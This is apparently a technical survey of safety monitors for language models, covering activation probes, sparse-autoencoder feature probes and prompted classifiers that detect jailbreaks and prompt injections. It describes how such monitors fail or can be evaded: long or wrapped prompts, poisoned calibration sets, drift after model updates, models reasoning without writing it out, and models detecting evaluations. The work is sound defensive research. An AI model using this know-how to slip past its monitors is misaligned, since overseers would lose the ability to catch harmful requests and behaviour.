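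Two other text classifiers, both versions of DeBERTa trained to detect injections, performed very differently from each other. ProtectAI's version flagged 4.2% of harmless prompts and caught 73.6% of jailbreaks, more than the activation probe caught even at a higher false-positive rate. But it caught only 8% of indirect injections and none of the plainly harmful requests. Deepset's version caught nearly every attack but also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts.

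A prompted model's results depend heavily on its instructions. Fomin tested four versions of the instructions for Llama on indirect injections. The lowest catch rate was 11%, with 1.4% of harmless prompts flagged, and the highest was 93%, with 18.9% flagged. The second version, which told Llama to act as a security analyst, flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one dataset. The best usable version included three worked examples and caught 46% of injections at a false-positive rate of 3.5%, while the probe caught 68% at about the same false-positive rate. A fifth version asked Llama to reason before answering, but it ran out of space before giving a verdict.

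Some attacks arrive in the results of tools that an AI agent uses. The input formats of LlamaGuard and PromptGuard 2 can't represent descriptions of those tools, so Fomin couldn't test those classifiers on such attacks. The prompted Llama could process the tool information when he wrote it out as ordinary text, but it caught only 21.5% of the attacks, compared with 94.5% for the probe at the same false-positive rate.

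### Longer prompts and longer conversations

Changes in prompt length are difficult for activation probes. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, mostly using short prompts. In one test, they placed such requests before, after or among whole code repositories, producing prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Another test used a conversation that began innocently and became malicious over several turns.

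They compared the probes with Gemini models prompted to classify the same text. The last column gives the weighted error described earlier, calculated over all nine test sets:

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless conversations flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% | 2.04% |
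| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 55.4% | 0.2% | 27.4% | 14.8% | 3.71% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% | 2.38% |
| Rolling attention probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% | 2.64% |

The attention probe failed on long prompts because it averages over every token. Suppose it gives each of ten attack tokens 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token. In a prompt of 500 tokens, the attack receives 95% of the total weight. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it receives about 1%, so the score depends almost entirely on the ordinary code.

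The rolling attention probe averages within windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. A long prompt therefore doesn't dilute an attack that fills one window. Like maximum pooling, this method raises more false alarms on long prompts.

A better way of combining tokens worked nearly as well as training on long prompts from the new distribution, which cost 22 times as much. Prompted text classifiers can also do poorly on long prompts, since Flash Lite missed more than half of the long attacks.

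On multi-turn conversations, prompted Flash missed fewer attacks than any probe in the table but also flagged more harmless conversations, so part of the difference comes from the monitors' decision thresholds. The false-alarm rates are also imprecise. They are all multiples of about 1.64%, which suggests that the test had only about 61 harmless conversations.

Which monitor caught more disguised requests depended on the disguise. The rolling attention probe missed 2.4% of attacks that used publicly known jailbreaks, while prompted Flash missed 8.7%. When Gemini 2.5 Pro hid the request inside a story, the probe missed 42.5% and prompted Flash missed 20.7%. Averaging these results into one score would hide that the monitors have different weaknesses.

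### Using both kinds together

Kramár and colleagues combined a probe with a language model, Gemini, in a cascade. The probe first scores each prompt. Prompts that score below a lower threshold pass, those above a higher threshold are flagged, and Gemini classifies only the uncertain ones in between.

The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as Gemini, so the cascade's cost depends almost entirely on how often it calls Gemini. One version had a lower weighted error than prompted Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either monitor alone. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

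A cascade can't correct the probe's confident mistakes. Suppose the lower threshold is 0.2, and a new format reduces the scores of some attacks from 0.5 to 0.1. The cascade wouldn't send those attacks to Gemini, which might have recognised all of them. An operator can check for this by also sending a random sample of low-scoring prompts to the language model.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, describes a system that also screens all traffic using little compute and sends only suspicious exchanges to a stage that uses more. The system also combines the scores of linear activation probes with those of a separate text classifier. If the probe gives an attack 0.1 and the text classifier gives it 0.95, their average is 0.525, which is enough to flag it at a threshold of 0.5. The text classifier's score can therefore outweigh the probe's on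 any exchange that both score.

The system used about one-fortieth as much computation as Anthropic's baseline classifier and refused 0.05% of production traffic. Anthropic tested it with more than 1,700 hours of attempts to break it, which is closer to an adaptive attack than the fixed shifts in most of the other studies. Its probes use activations from many layers. Kramár and colleagues used single-layer probes and did not compare the two designs. Both systems use raw activations, so their results show the value of probes in general but not of interpretability-derived features.

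### When the model changes

Updating a model changes the activations that a prompt produces, so a probe reading those activations can face a distribution shift even if users write exactly what they wrote before. The probe may then score the same prompt differently, while a text classifier's score stays the same.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two models, froze the probes, and measured their AUROC again after twelve kinds of model update. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases after quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory. It fell that much in 43% of cases after fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and in 54% after fine-tuning a quantized model.

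How often the probes degraded also depended on what they detected. Probes for personal data had a drop of at least 0.05 in 57% of cases, compared with 36% for harmful prompts, 21% for high-stakes conversations and 8% for a probe that separates unsafe prompts from safe ones that resemble them. The personal-data probes degraded most after the fine-tuning run that taught the models to rewrite text without personal data.

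Retraining the probes on the new activations restored most of the lost performance, so the models still represented the information, but in a different direction. Duan also repaired the probes without labels by running the same prompts through the old and new models, learning a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applying the old probe to the result. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, although Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or raised AUROC above 0.70.

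AUROC can miss the failure that operators notice first, a change in the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with a publicly released successor. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one other. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

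AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in those 11 comparisons, and none of the 18 probes would have counted as stale under Duan's criteria. If 100 of 10,000 prompts are harmful and a monitor catches 90 of them, the worst case would reduce the share of its flags that are correct from nearly half to about 6%.

Resetting the threshold returned the false-positive rate to its target in all nine comparisons of the study's first phase, without new labels. The operator keeps a set of harmless prompts, runs them through the new model, and picks the threshold that flags 1% of them. Mapping the new model's activations onto the old model's was less reliable. It preserved AUROC but often left the false-positive rate off target by more than a factor of 1.5.

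The stored prompts then need protection from tampering. With 1,000 of them, a target of flagging 1% sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score. If an attacker replaces ten with harmful prompts that score very high, the threshold rises to the lowest of those ten scores, and the monitor flags only prompts that score at least that high. Shire and Kim found that a monitor reset this way caught between 0.6% and 1.7% of harmful prompts.

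Both studies used linear probes on activations. In a feature probe, the dictionary and the classifier both depend on the old model, so an operator would have to check both after a model update. Updating a dictionary also takes much more data and computation than refitting a small classifier.

Goodfire's sidecar design avoids the problem, since Rakuten can replace the agent's model and leave the monitor's Llama unchanged. This partly offsets the extra compute needed to run a second model. However, the sidecar receives only the text that the two models share, so it can't detect what the agent's model represents internally but doesn't write.

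### Describing activations in words

That unwritten information matters more and more for monitoring a model's own behaviour. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A text classifier that monitors written reasoning has less evidence after such an update, so text monitors can also become less effective when a model changes. A classifier that checks only users' messages doesn't have this problem.

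*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method developed at Anthropic for reading activations without a fixed dictionary or a trained probe. The method trains two copies of a language model together. The first turns an activation vector into a few paragraphs of text, and the second tries to rebuild the vector from that text. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. After training, the reconstructions explain 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

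An operator could use this as a monitor by having a language model check the descriptions for signs of, say, deception. Changing the target would require only a new instruction, so the monitor couldn't learn shortcuts from a small labelled training set. But unfamiliar input could still mislead the models that write and check the descriptions, since they also learned from training data.

The descriptions also contain invented details. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. General themes were more often right than details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more often true. A monitor should therefore give more weight to repeated themes than to a single alarming phrase.

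Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the descriptions reveal that Claude Opus 4.6 suspects it is being tested. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as positive if the description for any of them mentioned an evaluation. Positive transcripts were more common in tests than in real use, and less common when the tests were rewritten to be more realistic. Two of 50 real coding sessions were positive, and both were about designing evaluations.

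Like maximum pooling, the rule can give a false alarm because of a single error. If each description had a 0.1% chance of wrongly mentioning an evaluation, checking 50 per transcript would give false alarms in about 5% of transcripts. The rule also takes a lot of compute, because a full-sized language model has to write every description.

A cheaper kind of monitor uses a model's individual neurons and needs no labelled examples. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by the text that activates them and by their effect on the model's output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

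According to Lindsey, Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The evaluation-awareness tests come closest to testing these tools under distribution shift, because they compare artificial settings with real ones. However, nobody can observe what the model believes, so these tests have no known right answers. They also don't measure whether the tools' descriptions catch unfamiliar attacks better than a probe or a text classifier would. Running all three methods on labelled attacks from a source none of them had seen would answer that.

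## Where do feature probes lose the signal?

Feature probes start from the same activations as activation probes, but they did worse in most of the comparisons that involved a shift. Some useful signal must be lost, or become harder to use, between the activation vector and the probe's prediction. Researchers have measured several ways this can happen. The reconstruction can leave out part of the signal, and the dictionary's training text can lack the concepts a monitor needs. Features can also change when only the presentation of a request changes, or fail to match the model's own concepts. A better autoencoder would help much more with some of these problems than with others.

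### Signal left in the residual

A feature probe never receives the residual, the part of an activation vector that the features fail to rebuild. To measure what this costs, Smith and colleagues rebuilt each vector from its features and trained an ordinary linear probe on the rebuilt vectors. Such a probe can use every direction, as an activation probe can, so the result doesn't depend on how anyone selects features. The table shows how much AUROC it lost compared with a probe on the original activations, in DeepMind's test with unfamiliar jailbreaks:

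| Dictionary | Training prompts | New prompts, same sources | Unfamiliar jailbreaks and sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The probe lost almost nothing on familiar sources and 16 to 27 times as much on unfamiliar ones. A likely reason is that an activation vector contains several signs of harmful intent that agree in the training data. If the reconstruction drops one of them, a newly trained probe can use the others and score just as well, until it meets new data in which the signs no longer agree. The reconstructions may also have kept all the information but led the probe to learn a worse direction. Training a probe on reconstructions of some of the unfamiliar prompts and testing it on the rest would help distinguish these explanations, because a high score would mean that the information was still there.

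The training objective gives a reason to expect some real loss of signal. It adds a penalty of λ for each active feature, so activating a feature lowers the objective only if it reduces squared error by more than λ. Suppose a concept has strength s and its direction is at a right angle to everything else in the activation. Leaving it out adds s² to the squared error. If λ is 1, activating a feature for a concept with strength 2 lowers the objective because it reduces the error by 4, but for a concept with strength 0.5 the reduction is only 0.25, which is less than the penalty. A linear probe has no such cutoff. It can give the weak direction a large weight, and it will separate the prompts well if little else varies along that direction.

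Rahman blames this effect for the poor performance of feature probes in SAEGuardBench. In an analysis of safety-related directions, the second principal component accounted for 13% of the variance in the reconstructions and 58% of the variance in the residuals. But these percentages are shares of different totals. If the reconstructions contained 90% of the total variance, they would still hold about twice as much of that component as the residuals. The percentages also don't show how well the component separates attacks from harmless prompts.

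*Decodability is Not Causality* measured the loss for one fixed probe, which reads layer 20 of Qwen3-8B and detects code that passes its visible tests by hard-coding the answers. The probe's margin on the original activations was 3.84. Because the probe is linear, that margin splits exactly into 1.00 from the reconstruction (26%) and 2.84 from the residual (74%). Removing the 50 features that best accounted for the probe's output changed 32.7% of its classifications on reconstructed activations, but only 2.1% on the originals.

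A probe trained on features from the start might do better than the 26% suggests, because it could use other directions. The loss also depends on which probe is paired with which dictionary. The 26% comes from a side test, and the study's main experiment used a Gemma dictionary whose reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the originals.

Bricken and colleagues found that a classifier trained on the residual alone detected bioweapons questions about as well as one trained on features. They suggest, but didn't test, that this happened because their autoencoders penalised the size of feature values, which makes the values too small. For example, if a concept has strength 1 and the loss is (1 − z)² + 0.4z, the best value of z is 0.8, and the residual still contains the concept at strength 0.2. A linear classifier can compensate for the low strength with a larger weight,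 so the result may not mean that the dictionary leaves out as much as it captures.

If shrinkage is the cause, the residual contains a faint copy of the signal already in the features. That copy doesn't fully explain why adding the residual closed the gap wherever features had done worse than raw activations, so the features probably also lacked some of the signal. Shrinkage is also unlikely to explain DeepMind's losses, because the Gemma Scope objective penalises how many features are active, not how strongly they activate.

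A better autoencoder could reduce this loss but probably not eliminate it. Allowing more active features per token makes the residual smaller, but as long as training minimises total squared error, the directions with the most variance improve first, and those may not be the ones a monitor needs. Whitening addresses this by rescaling the activations before training so that every direction has about the same variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) cites work by Saraswatula and Klindt in which whitening improved sparse probing even though reconstruction got worse. An operator can also give the probe the residual as an extra input, but then part of every score comes from a vector that nobody can interpret.

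### A dictionary trained on the wrong text

Missing training data is the easiest of these problems to fix. An autoencoder learns a concept only if the concept is common enough in its training text to affect the average loss. Leaving out a concept with strength 1 raises the average squared error by 0.01 if the concept appears in one token in 100, but by only 0.00001 if it appears in one token in 100,000. The training pressure to give the rarer concept a feature is therefore a thousand times weaker.

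*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* showed this with artificial activations built from 3,200 known concepts. The most common concepts were active in about one example in 16, and the rarest in about one in 300,000. The autoencoders had 3,200 features, enough for every concept, and explained 71% of the variance, but three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the concepts, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43%. A concept that matters for detecting attacks may be as rare in ordinary web text as the concepts these autoencoders missed.

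Adding text from the monitor's own domain makes such concepts more common. DeepMind's chat fine-tuning did this and closed about half the gap between sparse feature probes and the activation probe. It helped the probes on reconstructions much less, reducing their loss on unfamiliar jailbreaks by only a fifth, from 0.048 to 0.039. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have helped mainly by gathering the relevant signal into fewer features, and less by preserving more of it. The 0.009 drop could also be due to chance, since there was only one test set.

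Anthropic's extra biology text improved results on every test set except the "human" one. Bricken and colleagues report that the extra text was synthetic, which may explain the exception. A dictionary trained on text about pathogens written by a language model could represent synthetic prompts in fine detail without improving results on other kinds of prompts. DeepMind's gains are more encouraging in this respect because they appeared on jailbreaks and sources that were new to the probe.

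Some of the mismatch can lie outside the dictionary. At Anthropic, adding the missing "Human" and "Assistant" tags to the classifier's data improved the feature probe before the team changed the dictionary. Consistent tags also mattered for the activation probe.

Smith and colleagues recommend starting with a dictionary trained on ordinary text and fine-tuning it on a small amount of chat data. Fine-tuning needs no labels, so an operator could keep updating the dictionary with real traffic. But the features change with each update, so the operator would have to refit the classifier. Updating also doesn't help with an unexpected shift until the operator has collected some of the new traffic.

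### The same request presented differently

Feature values can change a great deal when the request stays the same. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this in 27 public dictionaries for eight language models. They took 1,000 short prompts, such as a sentence about buying tickets for a jazz concert, and altered each one in six ways. They then compared the features active at the same word before and after the change. In the table, the first percentage is the share of features active in both versions, out of those active in either. The second is the share of features in the altered version that were not active in the original:

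| Change to the prompt | Active in both versions | Newly active |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated sentence added | 38% | 46% |
| Competing task added | 36% | 49% |
| Instruction about how to respond | 39% | 45% |
| Label or other format wrapper | 38% | 50% |
| Extra punctuation | 69% | 20% |
| A few words swapped | 78% | 13% |

Mei and Ma also looked at features that changed a lot and moved in the same direction in at least four of five variants. In all 27 dictionaries, added context and wrappers moved these features more than punctuation and word swaps did. This is a concern for monitors because many jailbreaks wrap an ordinary harmful request.

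Much of the change comes from the language model, not the autoencoder. When Mei and Ma stopped the Pythia model from attending to the added text, the response to an unrelated sentence fell to 5.5% of its original size. An activation probe receives the same altered activations, so this part of the problem affects it too.

However, the encoder can make a small change larger. Suppose a JumpReLU feature has a cutoff of 1, and a wrapper lowers the weighted sum behind it from 1.1 to 0.9. The feature's value drops from 1.1 to 0, while the output of a linear probe with the same direction would drop by only 0.2. In a TopK autoencoder, a feature can switch off when its own sum hasn't changed, because the wrapper has activated a stronger feature. Cutoffs can also help by hiding small changes, as in the earlier example of a Korean prompt.

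Whether a changed feature affects the verdict depends on its weight. A prompt's margin is its distance on the correct side of the threshold t:

margin = y(score − t)

Here y is 1 for a harmful prompt and −1 for a harmless one. If feature i changes by Δz_i and has weight w_i, it reduces the margin by

erosion = −y · w_i · Δz_i

Suppose a harmful prompt scores 1.2 on a monitor with a threshold of 0.5, so its margin is 0.7. A wrapper lowers a feature with weight 2 by 0.3, which reduces the score by 0.6, and raises a feature with weight −0.5 by 0.4, which reduces it by another 0.2. The margin falls to −0.1, and the monitor misses the prompt. A feature with zero weight could change by 5 without affecting the score.

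Mei and Ma trained feature probes on 1,200 harmful and harmless prompts, then tested them on other prompts before and after altering them. AUROC changed little. On Gemma 3 4B, it was 0.941 on the original test prompts and between 0.926 and 0.938 on the altered ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.919 on the originals and between 0.906 and 0.923 on the altered ones. Altering the prompts changed 4.2% to 9.5% of verdicts, depending on the model and the alteration.

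The size of the feature changes poorly predicted how much the margin fell. On Llama, extra punctuation reduced the average margin by 0.46, while an unrelated sentence had no clear effect even though it changed the features about twice as much. Prompts that started close to the threshold were most likely to fail repeatedly.

Some of the damage was drift, where the scores of harmless and harmful prompts move in the same direction, and AUROC largely misses this. On Gemma, added context and wrappers raised scores more than punctuation and word swaps did, by 0.34 for harmless prompts and 0.37 for harmful ones. The average margin can hide the drift too, because harmful prompts gain about as much margin as harmless ones lose.

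Mei and Ma didn't run an activation probe on the same prompts, so the study can't show whether features made the monitor more or less sensitive to presentation. Adding 6,000 randomly chosen altered prompts to the training data left the average AUROC on altered test prompts about the same, so more varied training was not a simple fix.

Unusual inputs also activate more features. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, trained a small GPT-2 model on simple stories without typos. When they put a typo in every word, the stories activated nearly 30% more distinct features at one of the model's later layers. Typos in exam questions had a similar effect on Llama 3.1 8B, and typos in 5% of the words lowered its accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0%. So the typos disrupted the language model itself, not only its dictionary.

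Jailbreaks showed the same pattern. Among the 100 features most correlated with a jailbreak's success on Llama, successful attacks activated 10.2 on average and failed ones 5.3. Part of this gap follows from selecting features by their correlation with success, but successful attacks also activated more features overall.

A probe with a weight for every feature in the dictionary is more exposed to such additional features than a k-sparse probe, which ignores most of them. Maximum pooling could make this worse. The main experiments in Suresh and colleagues don't include a harm probe, so the size of the effect on a monitor is unknown. The effect would also differ between autoencoder designs, since a TopK autoencoder always has the same number of active features.

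Reconstruction error rose along with the number of features, so more of an unusual input ends up in the residual, where a feature probe can't use it. An operator could treat both measurements as a warning. Suresh and colleagues combine them into one score, which averaged 528 for clean stories and 569 when half the words had typos. A monitor could send prompts with high scores to a check that uses more compute. The warning would miss milder cases, because when only a fifth of the words had typos, the scores overlapped considerably with those for clean text.

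A better encoder could reduce the jumps that cutoffs cause, and a better dictionary might need fewer stray features to represent a misspelt word. But even with both, the language model would still process a wrapped request differently from an unwrapped one.

### Features that may not be the model's concepts

The case for feature probes depends on a dictionary's features corresponding to concepts the model uses. To test how well the usual evaluations measure this, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which part of the network stayed at or near its random starting values. In one version, the decoder's directions stayed fixed. In another, they could move only slightly. In a third, the encoder's directions were random and fixed, so adjusting a feature's cutoff was the only way training could change when that feature switched on.

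The random versions did surprisingly well at classifying text by profession, language, news topic and similar categories. With a single feature from Gemma 2 2B, the fully trained autoencoder was 72% accurate and the best random version 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. With five features, they were 85% and 80% accurate. The gap was wider at a later layer, where the trained autoencoder was 81% accurate and the best random version 76% with one feature, and 90% and 83% with five.

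The number of features alone can explain much of this. The dictionary had 73,728 features in a space of 2,304 dimensions. Among that many random directions, the closest to any given concept's direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.09 with it. Suppose the ideal direction separates two classes by ten standard deviations and the noise is equal in all directions. The closest random direction then separates them by 0.9 standard deviations, enough to classify about 67% of a balanced test set correctly.

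Such a feature would be fragile after a shift. With a cosine similarity of 0.09, less than 1% of its squared length lies along the concept, so a change in almost anything else could alter its value. A good score on familiar data therefore doesn't show that a feature represents the concept in its label. *Sanity Checks* used only familiar data, and it presents its results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of the autoencoders themselves. Comparing the random and trained versions on unfamiliar jailbreaks would be more informative for monitoring. If the trained dictionary's lead grew after the shift, that would be evidence that training had found something more durable than a chance match.

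Delisle and Tan identify one reason training can produce arbitrary features. In many language models, a few coordinates take enormous values at certain tokens, often including the first. These massive activations can make a single direction account for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in a model's middle layers, and an autoencoder can reconstruct that direction in many ways.

For example, the vector (1.6, 0) is 1.6 times a feature pointing along (1, 0). It is also the sum of two features pointing along (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with strength 1, because their second coordinates cancel. For a TopK autoencoder with room for 64 active features, the training loss is the same for both solutions, so which one it learns depends on its random starting point. If it learns the pair, removing one feature leaves an unwanted 0.6 or −0.6 in the second coordinate, which can badly disrupt the model's predictions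 and make an arbitrary feature look important.

In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features that mattered most to the model's predictions had no close match in a second dictionary trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

Massive activations also make reconstruction look better than it is. Delisle and Tan's autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance, but the dominant direction accounted for about 99.89% of the variance. The autoencoders failed to explain a third of the remaining 0.11%, which is only about 0.04% of the total. A near-perfect score can therefore hide a large loss in the directions where a safety signal might be.

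Delisle and Tan fixed this fault by removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, the share of the 50 most important features that reappeared in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. A penalty on the size of feature values also worked in GPT-2. In the example above, such a penalty favours the single feature, which has a total strength of 1.6, over the pair, which has a total of 2.

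The repair barely changed probe accuracy. On four tasks, including sentiment and news topics, the average accuracy of probes using 20 features from the repaired dictionaries was within one percentage point of that of probes using ordinary features. The test data resembled the training data, so the repair could still help after a distribution shift.

Massive activations also probably don't explain DeepMind's result. The two Gemma 2 models were the least affected of the ten that Delisle and Tan studied, and the public Gemma Scope dictionaries showed almost no hidden reconstruction error. In Llama-3.1-8B, the problem mostly affects the first token, which many monitors don't read.

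Even after the repair, only 44% to 68% of a dictionary's features reappeared in another run. Two teams that train the same autoencoder on the same data could therefore get k-sparse probes that use different features and fail on different prompts. Delisle and Tan cite Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that groups of features mostly span the same directions from run to run even when individual features differ. A probe that combines many features should therefore depend less on the random start than one that uses three or four, but its outputs would be harder to explain.

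## Can readable features be used to find and remove shortcuts?

A feature probe can be useful to its developers even if it misses more attacks than an activation probe, because they can look up what its most heavily weighted features respond to. Teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have found shortcuts in their training data this way. Removing a shortcut is harder. So far, deleting suspicious features has done little to make safety monitors more accurate on new data. The best-known success came on a task where deleting a few kinds of words works about as well.

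### Finding a shortcut

After training their bioweapons classifier, Bricken and colleagues looked at the prompts that activated its most important features. One feature with a large negative weight, which pushed the verdict towards "harmless", responded to instructions about academic formatting. It was active in 10% to 15% of the prompts in three of the synthetic datasets, and a strong majority of its activity was on harmless prompts. Formatting doesn't determine whether a request is harmful, so the classifier had learned a shortcut from a correlation that held in those datasets. The same shortcut also misled the activation probe.

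Smith and colleagues found the question-mark shortcut in their data (only the harmless prompts included questions) by inspecting the features that best separated the two classes. The data had other formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets, so the team standardised the format before running the main experiment. They doubt they would have noticed the question marks using linear probes unless they had also read through the data by hand.

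The dictionary doesn't have to come from the monitored model, because the flaw is in the training prompts. A team could run those prompts through Gemma 2, which has public dictionaries, before training a monitor on a larger model that has none.

However, Kantamneni and colleagues showed that an ordinary activation probe can also expose such a flaw, without a dictionary. One of their 113 tasks is to distinguish text written by ChatGPT from text written by people. A single dictionary feature that responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation reached an AUROC of 0.82 on this task. This led the team to check how the texts ended, and they found that the AI-written ones were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The probes read only the last token, so they could use this difference. When the team then ran its activation probe on 2.8 million tokens of general text,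 the highest-scoring tokens were also punctuation.

Features still have a practical advantage because a person can check each feature in a probe separately, and public websites already describe many of them. An activation probe has only one direction, so its highest-scoring texts mostly show its strongest tendency, and a weaker shortcut can go unnoticed. However, the feature descriptions can be wrong. One feature detected places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so anyone who relied on it would have reported a shortcut that wasn't there.

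An operator could also look for shortcuts by showing a language model samples of harmful and harmless prompts and asking what distinguishes them. According to *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), earlier work on describing how two datasets differ mainly used language models. Neither Anthropic nor DeepMind reports comparing features with this method. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that features are especially good for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for, even if they are less effective for acting on known ones. The shortcuts that Anthropic and DeepMind found fit the first claim, and most attempts to remove shortcuts fit the second.

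### A score for suspicious features

Inspecting features by hand takes a long time, so Fomin devised a score that flags suspicious ones automatically. He trains a feature probe on all his datasets, then retrains it with each dataset left out in turn. The retention score of feature j is

r_j = the minimum over i of (weight of j without dataset i) / (weight of j with all datasets)

Here is an invented example with three datasets:

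| Feature | Full weight | Without A | Without B | Without C | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roleplay | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 0.85 |
| Secret password | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 0.10 |

The roleplay feature keeps at least 85% of its weight whichever dataset is missing. The password feature loses 90% of its weight without dataset B. If a weight changes sign, the ratio is negative and Fomin sets the score to zero. He calls a feature a shortcut if its score is below 0.5.

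Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 (44%) were shortcuts on Gemma-3-27B. The Llama figure ranges from 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 to 56% with a cutoff of 0.7.

Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts were active at least 1.5 times as often on harmful prompts as on harmless ones, so someone checking only how well a feature separates the two classes might have kept them. One of these six features retained 3% of its weight when Fomin left out the jayavibhav dataset.

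A feature can be relevant to harm and still get a low score. Mosscap contains nearly all the password-extraction attacks in the collection, so a feature that correctly detects them would lose most of its weight without Mosscap and count as a shortcut. More of the Llama shortcuts depended on Mosscap than on any other dataset. A feature unrelated to harm can also get a high score if every dataset has the same flaw. For example, if the harmful prompts in every dataset were commands and the harmless ones questions, a question-mark feature would keep its weight whichever dataset was left out.

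The number of shortcuts also doesn't predict how well a probe transfers. Moving the Llama feature probe to the last token of the formatted prompt improved its average AUROC on held-out mixed datasets but also raised the share of shortcuts from about 30% to 46%.

### Why deleting shortcuts changes so little

Deleting the 14 shortcut features on Llama lowered AUROC by 0.1 points, from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin calls this pooled AUROC in his discussion, but his appendix gives it as the average within the mixed datasets. The change is small because larger changes on individual datasets nearly cancel out, including a gain of 2.8 points on deepset and a loss of 2.4 on jayavibhav. Deleting the 22 shortcut features on Gemma raised accuracy by 0.7 points.

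According to Fomin, this happens because other features compensate for the deleted ones. For example, suppose three features each have a value of 1 whenever Mosscap's system prompt is present, and a probe gives each a weight of 1 and subtracts a constant of 1.5. Every prompt with that system prompt then scores 1.5, and the probe flags any score above zero. Deleting one of the features lowers the score to 0.5, so the probe still flags all these prompts. If the developer also retrains the probe, the weights on the other two features can rise to 1.5 each, which restores the original score of 1.5.

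A dictionary of 131,072 features is large enough to contain many such duplicates. By Fomin's definition, about 86 (43%) of the 200 features with the largest weights on Llama are shortcuts. Deleting 14 leaves about 72 of these, plus any shortcuts with smaller weights. Deleting all 86 might work better, but it would also remove more features that detect real attacks.

Even the gain on Gemma may be slightly overstated. The retention scores come from probes trained on every dataset, including the one later used for testing, so the choice of features to delete depends partly on labels that an operator wouldn't have for new traffic.

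Fomin's other repairs did no better. The table shows how each one changed accuracy on held-out datasets, in percentage points:

| Repair | Model | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Delete shortcut features | Gemma-3-27B | +0.7 |
| Penalise activations that reveal the dataset | Llama-3.1-8B | +0.4 |
| Balance harmful and harmless prompts within each dataset | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 |
| Balance types of attack | Llama-3.1-8B | −0.8 |
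| Give small datasets more weight (two versions) | Llama-3.1-8B | −0.5 and −1.0 |
| Remove the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | Llama-3.1-8B | −1.75 |

Removing the 16 directions that identify a dataset raised accuracy on LLMail by 21.4 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4. Removing 16 random directions changed average accuracy by only 0.02 points. So the directions that identify a dataset also carry some information about harm, which is lost when they are removed.

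Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic got a similar result when they set just the academic-formatting feature to zero and retrained the classifier. Performance didn't change on the "human" dataset and fell on most of the synthetic ones. The shortcut gives the right answer on several of those synthetic datasets, so the drop isn't surprising. An operator who judged the repair by data from the same source would reject it, even if it helped elsewhere.

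Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether a language model could choose which features to delete. They took three tasks on which feature probes had transferred badly and, for each, selected the eight features that best separated the training examples. One language model described what each feature responds to, and another ranked the descriptions by relevance to the task. For the "living room" task, the second model ranked "mentions of living rooms" first and a feature about the materials of scientific experiments last.

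Keeping only the top-ranked feature instead of all eight raised AUROC on the shifted data by 0.024 on the "living room" task and by 0.052 on an entailment task. On the third task, recognising politicians, it apparently lowered AUROC by 0.077. (The paper has "increases", but it concludes that the task needs all eight features, which makes sense only if AUROC fell.)

The gains were modest compared with what the probes had lost. For example, deleting seven features can't make the remaining "living room" feature respond to French. The ranking model also had information about how the test data would differ, which an operator usually lacks. Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that shortcuts were not the main reason their feature probes transferred badly.

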